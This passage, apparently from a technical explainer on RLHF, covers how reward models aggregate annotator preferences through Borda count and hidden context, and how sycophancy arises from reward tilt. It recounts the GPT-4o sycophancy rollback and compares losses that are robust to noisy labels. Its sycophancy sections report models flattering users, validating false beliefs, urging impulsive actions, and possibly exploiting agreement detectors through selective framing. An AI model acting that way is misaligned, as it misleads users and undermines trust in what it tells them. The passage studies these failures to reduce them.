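The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is zero when the policy always gives the same answer and highest when it gives all answers equally often. With r(A) = 1.39 and r(B) = 0, a policy that always gives A earns 1.39 in reward and nothing in entropy. An even split earns 0.69 from each, for the same total of 1.39. Giving A 80% of the time earns 1.11 in reward and 0.50 in entropy, and this total of 1.61 is the highest possible. In general, the objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence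 between the policy and the preference-matching distribution, so it is highest when the two are the same.

The researchers also show that essentially no other regulariser works. At the optimum, each answer's reward must equal log π plus a constant. To produce this, a regulariser R must satisfy R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant, and the only solutions are −log π plus terms that don't change which policy is best.

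The method worked poorly on real text because the bonus rewards a language model for spreading probability over the vast number of strings it can produce, almost all of them meaningless. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which measures how improbable each word of a text is under the model, rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard training. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

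They evaluated this version by measuring the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's relative probabilities for two sampled answers. It reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are clear improvements, but the policies were still far from matching the reward model. For comparison, if a reward model rates two answers equally and the policy always gives the same one, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. The OPT-1.3B model with the best result also wrote answers about twice as long as the standard model's and had slightly lower entropy, even though the method is meant to spread probability. Because the target was the reward model's preferences, the results do not show whether the policy came closer to what people prefer.

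Slocum and colleagues keep more of the standard method. They point out that the KL penalty does two jobs, keeping the policy's answers probable under the starting policy and encouraging variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. Writing α for the weight on variety and keeping τ for the other, the formula becomes

odds after training = (starting odds)^(τ/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

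With α = τ, this is standard RLHF. With α = 1 and τ = 0.1, a policy that initially gives A 10% of the time ends up giving it 76% of the time, close to A's 80% vote share.

In experiments with Mistral-7B, Soft Preference Learning produced more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual approach of sampling at a higher temperature. The best settings lay between standard training and α = 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may be one reason, since some exaggeration of the majority helps remove noise. In mathematics, the extra variety helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, but standard training did best on easy and medium ones.

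Dropping the starting policy as a reference looks risky. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus when training models of three sizes to write summaries. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, all three models over-optimised, and their reward rose while quality fell. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at lower learning rates. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a lower learning rate, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

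### When most labels and most people disagree

The majority in these formulas is a majority of labels, which need not be a majority of people. Suppose 60% of annotators lean slightly towards A and choose it with probability 0.6, while the other 40% strongly dislike it and choose it with probability 0.05. If everyone labels equally often, A's share of the labels is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38

A's score minus B's is ln(0.38/0.62) = −0.49. At τ = 0.1, a policy that starts out equally likely to give A or B ends up giving B about 99% of the time, although most people lean towards A.

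That may be reasonable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group prefers A by 0.41 points and the smaller group prefers B by 2.94, so the average across people favours B too. But labels only partly reflect strength of preference, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. If the larger group chose A with probability 0.85 and the smaller group with probability 0.01, A would win 51% of the labels, while the average would still favour B by 0.80 points.

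*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that a single policy for a varied population should maximise this average. It also proves that no method can reliably use anonymous labels to recover the ranking the average implies. Maximising the average assumes that one point of score means the same to everyone, which is hard to check.

### Borda count and hidden context

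With two answers, some score gap always reproduces the vote share exactly, but with three or more, there may be no set of scores that reproduces every vote share. This can happen even if each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, because a mixture of such annotators generally does not follow it, as Shirali and colleagues show.

The best fit is then a compromise. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each answer y gives

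average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over rivals z = average share of annotators who prefer y to z

The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher actual win rate always gets the higher score. The equation assumes ample data, a score for each answer that can be set independently, and an even mix of comparisons. Ranking candidates by their average win rate against all the others is a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to work by Ernst Zermelo that predates the Bradley–Terry model.

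The Borda count does not always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to equal numbers of votes on each pair, with A's score set to zero, gives these results:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
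| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats both rivals, but B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. At τ = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, the policy gives B about 95% of the time. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count rewards broad acceptability. It tends to select compromises and penalise divisive answers, which critics say favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

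Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied this result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they followed. When labels depend on hidden context, standard training combines the labels by Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score that information low, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones a great deal. The Borda count in effect averages how high each person ranks an answer, so how much each person has at stake makes little difference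 to the score. The researchers note that this also has an advantage, since giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Hidden context is harmless when it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. This case covers much of what people usually mean by noise, and the result agrees with the earlier finding that random flips leave the ranking intact.

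Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then had reward models score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 4% of these prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so on 52%, and one trained on both did so on 25%. The combined training data didn't show which instructions each annotator had followed, so the model learned a single score that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness.

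The Borda count also depends on which answers people compare. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising the share of a third answer in the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the two scores higher, although nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more labels would not help, because the result assumes unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, in which adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the scores of all the other answers. Near-duplicates are common because language models often produce many wordings of the same answer.

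It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries get the highest Borda count, but they win only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. A lead that small noticeably affects the policy only at very low values of τ.

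Shirali and colleagues found a more worrying result in survey data from the Pew Research Center, which had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated scores for each political group and found that the Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was no group's first choice. A modest change in the mix of comparisons changed the winner.

### When reward learning respects majorities

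In the three-answer example, a majority prefers A to each of the other answers, which makes A the Condorcet winner. Many voting theorists think such a candidate should always win, but the Borda count can choose another. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice despite this failing.

They reply that most datasets have only one label per pair. Each pair is then a clear win for one answer, and an answer's win rate is the share of its rivals it beats. This way of ranking candidates, called the Copeland rule, always puts a Condorcet winner first. Developers with several labels per pair can get the same result by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, A would then have two wins, B one and C none, so A would get the highest score.

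The explanation is limited because the "majority" is a single person when each pair has only one label. The proof also assumes that every pair of answers to a prompt has the same number of labels, which is rare in preference datasets. Xiao and colleagues themselves describe the benefit as largely incidental, a result of the cost of labelling.

Taking a majority vote before training is a sensible way to remove random errors, but it also removes the evidence that a minority disagreed. An 80/20 vote and a 51/49 vote both become a single win, so the training data no longer distinguishes a close decision from a clear one. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers aggregate votes this way and treat the discarded votes as noise.

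For a policy meant to represent everyone, Xiao and colleagues recommend matching the vote shares when there are two answers, as in the earlier work on preference matching. When there are more than two, they propose dividing annotators into groups whose preferences a Bradley–Terry model can fit, then averaging the groups' preferred distributions, weighted by group size. In the example, this would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. A single reward model with preference matching would instead give A 38%, B 51% and C 11%, even though every annotator prefers B to C.

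They suggest approximating the fairer distribution by the share of annotators who rank each answer first. Typical preference datasets don't contain enough information to do this, because an annotator who compares only two answers doesn't say which of all the possible answers they like best. A later section discusses methods that learn separate rewards for different groups.

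## When most annotators prefer agreement to truth

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of a reward model learning a bias that most annotators share. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's false belief, such as the belief that reheating makes the rice safe. How serious this is depends on how often annotators prefer such answers and how much of that preference the policy learns from the reward.

### What annotators prefer

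Anthropic researchers provided some of the first direct evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, and then used these features to predict the annotators' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

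The researchers then used 266 misconceptions to test whether agreement would be preferred to truth. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. This probably overstates the bias, because the bare corrections gave no details. The reward model usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

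The comparisons were difficult because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each false answer from 4,096 drafts. The crowd workers were also judging someone else's belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered. Many of their errors may have come from not knowing the facts, but the labels would look the same if they had preferred agreement.

A later audit by researchers at Meta suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how strongly answers in three human preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often annotators preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

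| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In much of the rest, annotators preferred the answer that agreed with a user who was right, which is what an assistant should do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that such labels could still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general, but they didn't train one to test this.

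The large Chatbot Arena figure is more worrying. On that public site, people vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. The figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

### When optimisation increases agreement

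Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when a biased reward makes the policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let A(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ)/Z, so its rate of agreement is the starting policy's average of A · exp(r/τ), divided by Z. Z is itself the starting policy's average of exp(r/τ). Subtracting the starting rate of agreement therefore leaves a covariance:

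change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/τ)) / Z

Training increases agreement exactly when this covariance, taken over the starting policy's answers, is positive. Writing p for the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ for the average of exp(r/τ) among agreeing and correcting answers, the same result becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The sign depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. A starting policy that almost never agrees with false beliefs is nearly immune, as Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1 − p), but only under gentle optimisation. If a policy agrees 1% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, training raises the rate to 2.7% at τ = 1, but to 99.6% at τ = 0.1.

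When τ is large, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the condition for agreement to increase is approximately that agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. This difference in averages is the reward tilt. When τ is small, the exponential gives the highest scores so much weight that comparing averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 0.3. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to 55% at τ = 2, but falls to 48% at τ = 1 and almost to zero at τ = 0.1.

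Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, all the other N − 1 draws must score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1). Since y could be any of the N draws, selection multiplies its starting probability by N · U(y)^(N−1), and

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

In best-of-N sampling with N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile of scores is 34 times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw, and one at the 90th percentile is about one-twelfth as likely. Only the order of the scores matters. Random labelling errors that shrink the reward gaps without changing the ranking would therefore slow the drift towards agreement in training but would not affect best-of-N.

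### From biased votes to a reward tilt

The tilt itself comes from the annotators. To predict it, Shapira and colleagues consider every pair made up of one agreeing answer and one correction. For each pair, they take the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average the results:

average log-odds = average of ln(share / (1 − share)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes exactly, these log-odds are the score gaps, so their average equals the reward tilt.

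Agreeing answers can win most of the votes against corrections and still have negative average log-odds. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers to the rice prompt might be plausible and each win 60% of the votes against any correction, while the tenth says that rice keeps for a week on the counter and wins 1%. Agreeing answers would then win 54% of the votes overall, but their average log-odds would be 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, because the tenth answer loses so heavily. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any overall majority short of unanimity.

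This exception offers little protection in practice. A policy trained on the rewards in the example can avoid the absurd answer and give the plausible false ones. Agreement rises from 50% to 57% at τ = 1 and to 98% at τ = 0.1, and it falls only if τ is above about 10, a hundred times the top of the usual range. Random slips weaken the exception further, even though they can't reverse the order of any two answers. If annotators record the wrong choice 5% of the time, the heavy defeats shrink much more than the narrow wins, and the average log-odds go from negative to +0.05.

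Real votes rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the sign of the average log-odds can give the wrong prediction. Shapira and colleagues show that the prediction still holds if the average is large enough compared with the reward model's error. If every vote share lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by two percentage points on average, average log-odds above 0.22 (a vote of about 55 to 45) guarantee a tilt towards agreement.

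Balancing the opinions in a dataset would not remove annotators' bias toward agreement. They may prefer one answer when the user supports a policy and the opposite answer when the user opposes it. The reward model can fit both sets of labels by rewarding answers that match the user's stated view.

### Testing the prediction

To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In another, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct any mistake, then scored all 128 using public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

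The three reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, but they scored agreeing answers higher on 30% to 40% of prompts, which is too many to ignore. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer.

The estimate is rough. The two instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for either. A reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging language would appear to favour agreement. A few prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

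The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and used best-of-N to select answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. This shows that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The researchers used existing reward models and did not examine the labels behind them, so the experiment does not show that biased annotators caused the tilt. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but they compared only one such pair.

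The theory helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, including endorsing a user's wrong answer to a question, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback on a text came to depend more on whether the user liked the text. A single reward model can reward corrections on one kind of prompt and agreement on another. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have been the only cause.

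### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract the advantage. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary trained policy, as measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. They prove that training with a corrected reward produces it:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), applied only to prompts with a false belief

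λ = τ · ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀

The penalty divides the weight of every agreeing answer by m₁/m₀, which is just enough to restore the starting rate of agreement. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so the policy still learns which corrections are clear and which are clumsy. The right λ depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, it is 0.40 at τ = 2 and zero at τ = 1. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single λ that holds agreement steady on average.

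The penalty can only stop training from making sycophancy worse, so a policy that begins by agreeing with a fifth of false beliefs will still do so after training. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, such as an AI judge or a small classifier. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any detector will make mistakes and that the policy may learn to exploit them, for instance by supporting a false belief through selective framing.

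The method must also identify which beliefs are false, which is harder. Otherwise, the penalty would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. This requires a reference signal, a check that doesn't come from the annotators' votes. A developer could consult food-safety guidance for a question about reheated rice, but there may be nothing to consult for a user's account of an argument with a friend.

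Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has yet tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF as well as the theory suggests.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler remedy that needs no detector. They began each conversation shown to the Claude 2 reward model with an added exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Selecting answers this way produced less sycophancy than using the ordinary reward model, but both methods did much worse than an ideal selector that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, when the best of 4,096 drafts from a deliberately sycophantic model was chosen, about 75% of the answers were sycophantic with the ordinary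 reward model and about 25% with the ideal selector.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of this kind happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the system prompt on Sunday night, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

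OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had already written in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

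This account fits the theory well. When a developer adds reward signals together, their tilts also add. If the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.2 points lower on average and the thumbs signal scores them one point higher, the combined reward favours agreement once the thumbs signal has more than a fifth of the primary signal's weight. Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in such ratings.

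OpenAI's checks before the launch did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and its general evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial.

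Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone complained that the new version was too eager to validate users. After the release, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

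A company's retrospective is good evidence of what the company changed, which tests it ran and why it went ahead. OpenAI had little reason to invent an account that reflects badly on its own decisions. The account is much weaker evidence about which change caused the problem. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It published no measurements comparing the model trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would settle the matter. The newspaper's version is more definite, but it relies on the conclusions of OpenAI's staff.

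Some evidence also suggests that the thumbs signal was not the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. User ratings seem to have contributed to the April failure, but this evidence doesn't support concluding that they would have caused it by themselves.

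### Evidence from deployed systems since then

Anthropic has since published data on how users rate its chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

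Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the model's advice, often with signs of regret. Users apparently give lower ratings when they notice a harm, but a person who has just accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. The data can't show that the distortion itself caused the higher ratings, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

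The same researchers tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers had picked up this preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select among them with best-of-N. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of problematic ones. This is mildly encouraging, because the reward model was less biased than the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem. The AI grader that classified the answers was also inconsistent.

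AI judges can favour agreement too, depending on the rules they follow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model to satisfy rules that promoted each of 20 qualities, and separately to satisfy rules that promoted its opposite. Models trained on the promoting rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rules and 37.9% for neutral rules. The effect is small, even though the researchers chose the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce it. Randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions.

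It is hard to say how much of the sycophancy in current systems comes from biased rewards, partly because sycophancy is hard to measure. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One test mainly covers explicit agreement about facts, and the other covers subtler forms of social validation.

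Sycophancy can also increase without any further training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that context from these conversations often made models more agreeable, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user before each question, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged seven percentage points and ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 across models. A biased reward may have taught these models to respond to such cues, but neither group traced the behaviour to training.

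## Correcting the loss and discarding suspect labels

A penalty on agreement works only where a developer can tell that the user's belief is false. Many other remedies need only the noisy labels. They either change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage or discard the labels that look wrong.

### Undoing random flips in the loss

If labels flip at random and the developer knows the flip rate ε, a small change to the loss cancels the effect on average. Write ℓ(A) for the ordinary loss when the label favours answer A, and ℓ(B) for the ordinary loss when it favours B. The aim is a new loss, ℓ*, whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. An annotator who means A records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, and the same goes for B, so ℓ* has to satisfy

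(1 − ε) ℓ*(A) + ε ℓ*(B) = ℓ(A)

(1 − ε) ℓ*(B) + ε ℓ*(A) = ℓ(B)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes ℓ*(B) and leaves

ℓ*(A) = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) · ℓ(A) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · ℓ(B)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) brought this unbiased loss to preference learning. At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. If the correct label is A, ℓ(A) gets an average weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and ℓ(B) gets 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, as intended.

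Under the Bradley–Terry model, ℓ(A) − ℓ(B) = −d, where d = r(A) − r(B). The unbiased loss is therefore the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times d. The extra term adds a constant push towards whichever answer is labelled as better, even when the label is wrong. This works because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the push restores the gaps that random flips shrink. In the earlier example, 20% flips turned an 80% preference into 68% of the labels. The unbiased loss is lowest where σ(d) = (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8, which is the original preference.

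Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies chance variation. The weights grow to 3 and −2 at ε = 0.4, and to 25.5 and −24.5 at ε = 0.49. With 25 labels on one pair, the estimate of an 80% preference has a standard error of 8 percentage points without flips, 16 at ε = 0.2 and 50 at ε = 0.4, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Even at ε = 0.2, the corrected preference can exceed 100%. If nine labels in ten favour A, it is 117%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. The same happens with any pair that has a single label, and only shared features and limited training restrain the gap.

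Label smoothing, an older heuristic, gives the two losses the positive weights 1 − ε and ε. This curbs overconfidence in the reward model, but it lowers the target in the example from 68% to 61%, so the gaps shrink further.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared these losses on a task where a small language model continues film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplies the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs, trained a reward model with each loss, and optimised a policy against it. The policy's average true reward was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, compared with 0.99 for standard training on clean labels. This is an easy test, because the flips were uniform and they had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

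They also applied the losses to HH-RLHF, whose true flip rate is unknown. They tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B and direct preference optimisation, the unbiased loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for the standard loss and 39% for smoothing. The 0.1 is a tuning parameter and a poor estimate of the true flip rate, because the held-out labels contain the same errors.

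Assuming the wrong flip rate distorts the score gaps between answers but doesn't change which answer in a pair scores higher, as long as the assumed rate is below one half. The correction therefore cannot reverse a majority bias, and it usually makes one worse. If 70% of annotators choose the friendly false answer about the rice and the developer assumes that 20% of labels are slips, the unbiased loss raises the false answer's predicted support to 83% and nearly doubles its lead in score, from 0.85 to 1.61.

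### An outlier term for each label

A single flip rate is a poor description of a dataset in which most labels are fine and a few are badly wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M, which gives every label i its own adjustment δᵢ:

P(recorded choice) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ)

A large δᵢ explains a label without any help from the scores, so the reward model no longer has to bend to fit it. To stop the adjustments from explaining everything, training adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ|, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. For a given reward model, the best adjustment has a simple formula:

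δᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), 0)

Under the standard loss, a label's influence on the score gap (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) is 1 − σ(gap), which approaches 1 when the reward model strongly contradicts the label. R3M caps this influence at λ without removing it. At λ = 0.9, R3M adjusts a label only if the reward model scores the rejected answer more than 2.2 points above the chosen one.

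Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the true one, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant error rate, even 5%, violates this condition. Their theorem sets the penalty so high that every δᵢ is zero, because no label's pull reaches 1, and R3M then reduces to the standard loss. The proof therefore shows that a vanishing share of wrong labels does little lasting harm under either method.

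The experiments are better evidence. In three simulated robot tasks, the researchers generated labels from the true reward, added several kinds of error, and measured each trained robot's return as a percentage of its return when trained with the true reward. When simulated annotators were very unreliable on close pairs, the Hopper robot reached 65% with R3M and 36% with the standard loss. R3M did better in all but one of 27 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. It performed worst when annotators got the clearest pairs wrong. Both methods essentially failed with the clearest quarter of the labels reversed, as the standard loss reached only 8% to 21% and R3M 16% to 26%.

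For language models, Bukharin and colleagues added the R3M adjustment to direct preference optimisation and trained Llama-2-7B on the original labels of HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results on 800 prompts per task. Compared with the standard loss, R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. These gains are encouraging but not conclusive, because each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points. R3M also beat the standard loss after the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random.

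R3M made an adjustment for only 1.2% of the dialogue labels, while Cleanlab flagged 39% of the same dataset when Pan and colleagues used it. This gap is another reason not to read either percentage as an error rate.

### A flip rate that depends on the answers

Annotators are more likely to err on some pairs than on others, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to learn where. Their method estimates a separate flip probability ε(x) for each pair, using logistic regression on the length of the answers, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the current reward margin. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice without flips, the probability of the label is

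(1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x) (1 − p)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this. Training first fits the flip model during a warm-up, then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy.

Given the correct flip rate and unlimited data, this flip-aware loss and the unbiased loss lead to the same scores, but individual labels affect training very differently under the two losses. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the score gap towards the recorded choice, with ε = 0.2 and, for R3M, λ = 0.5.

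| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Standard | Label smoothing | Unbiased | R3M | Flip-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The unbiased loss changes the model most where its prediction most contradicts the label, while the flip-aware loss almost ignores such labels. Giving them so little weight makes training more stable, but it also makes it harder for a correct label to change what the model learned early. If a label's estimated flip probability rises above one half, the flip-aware loss treats the label as evidence for the other answer. Methods that use a single flip rate below one half cannot do this.

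Xu and colleagues derived the loss for reward models but tested it with direct preference optimisation, where the policy's own probabilities supply the reward. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, using a logistic model to decide which ones. These are the accuracies on unflipped test pairs from UltraFeedback, for a model with a billion parameters:

| Loss | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
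|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Unbiased | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Flip-aware | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

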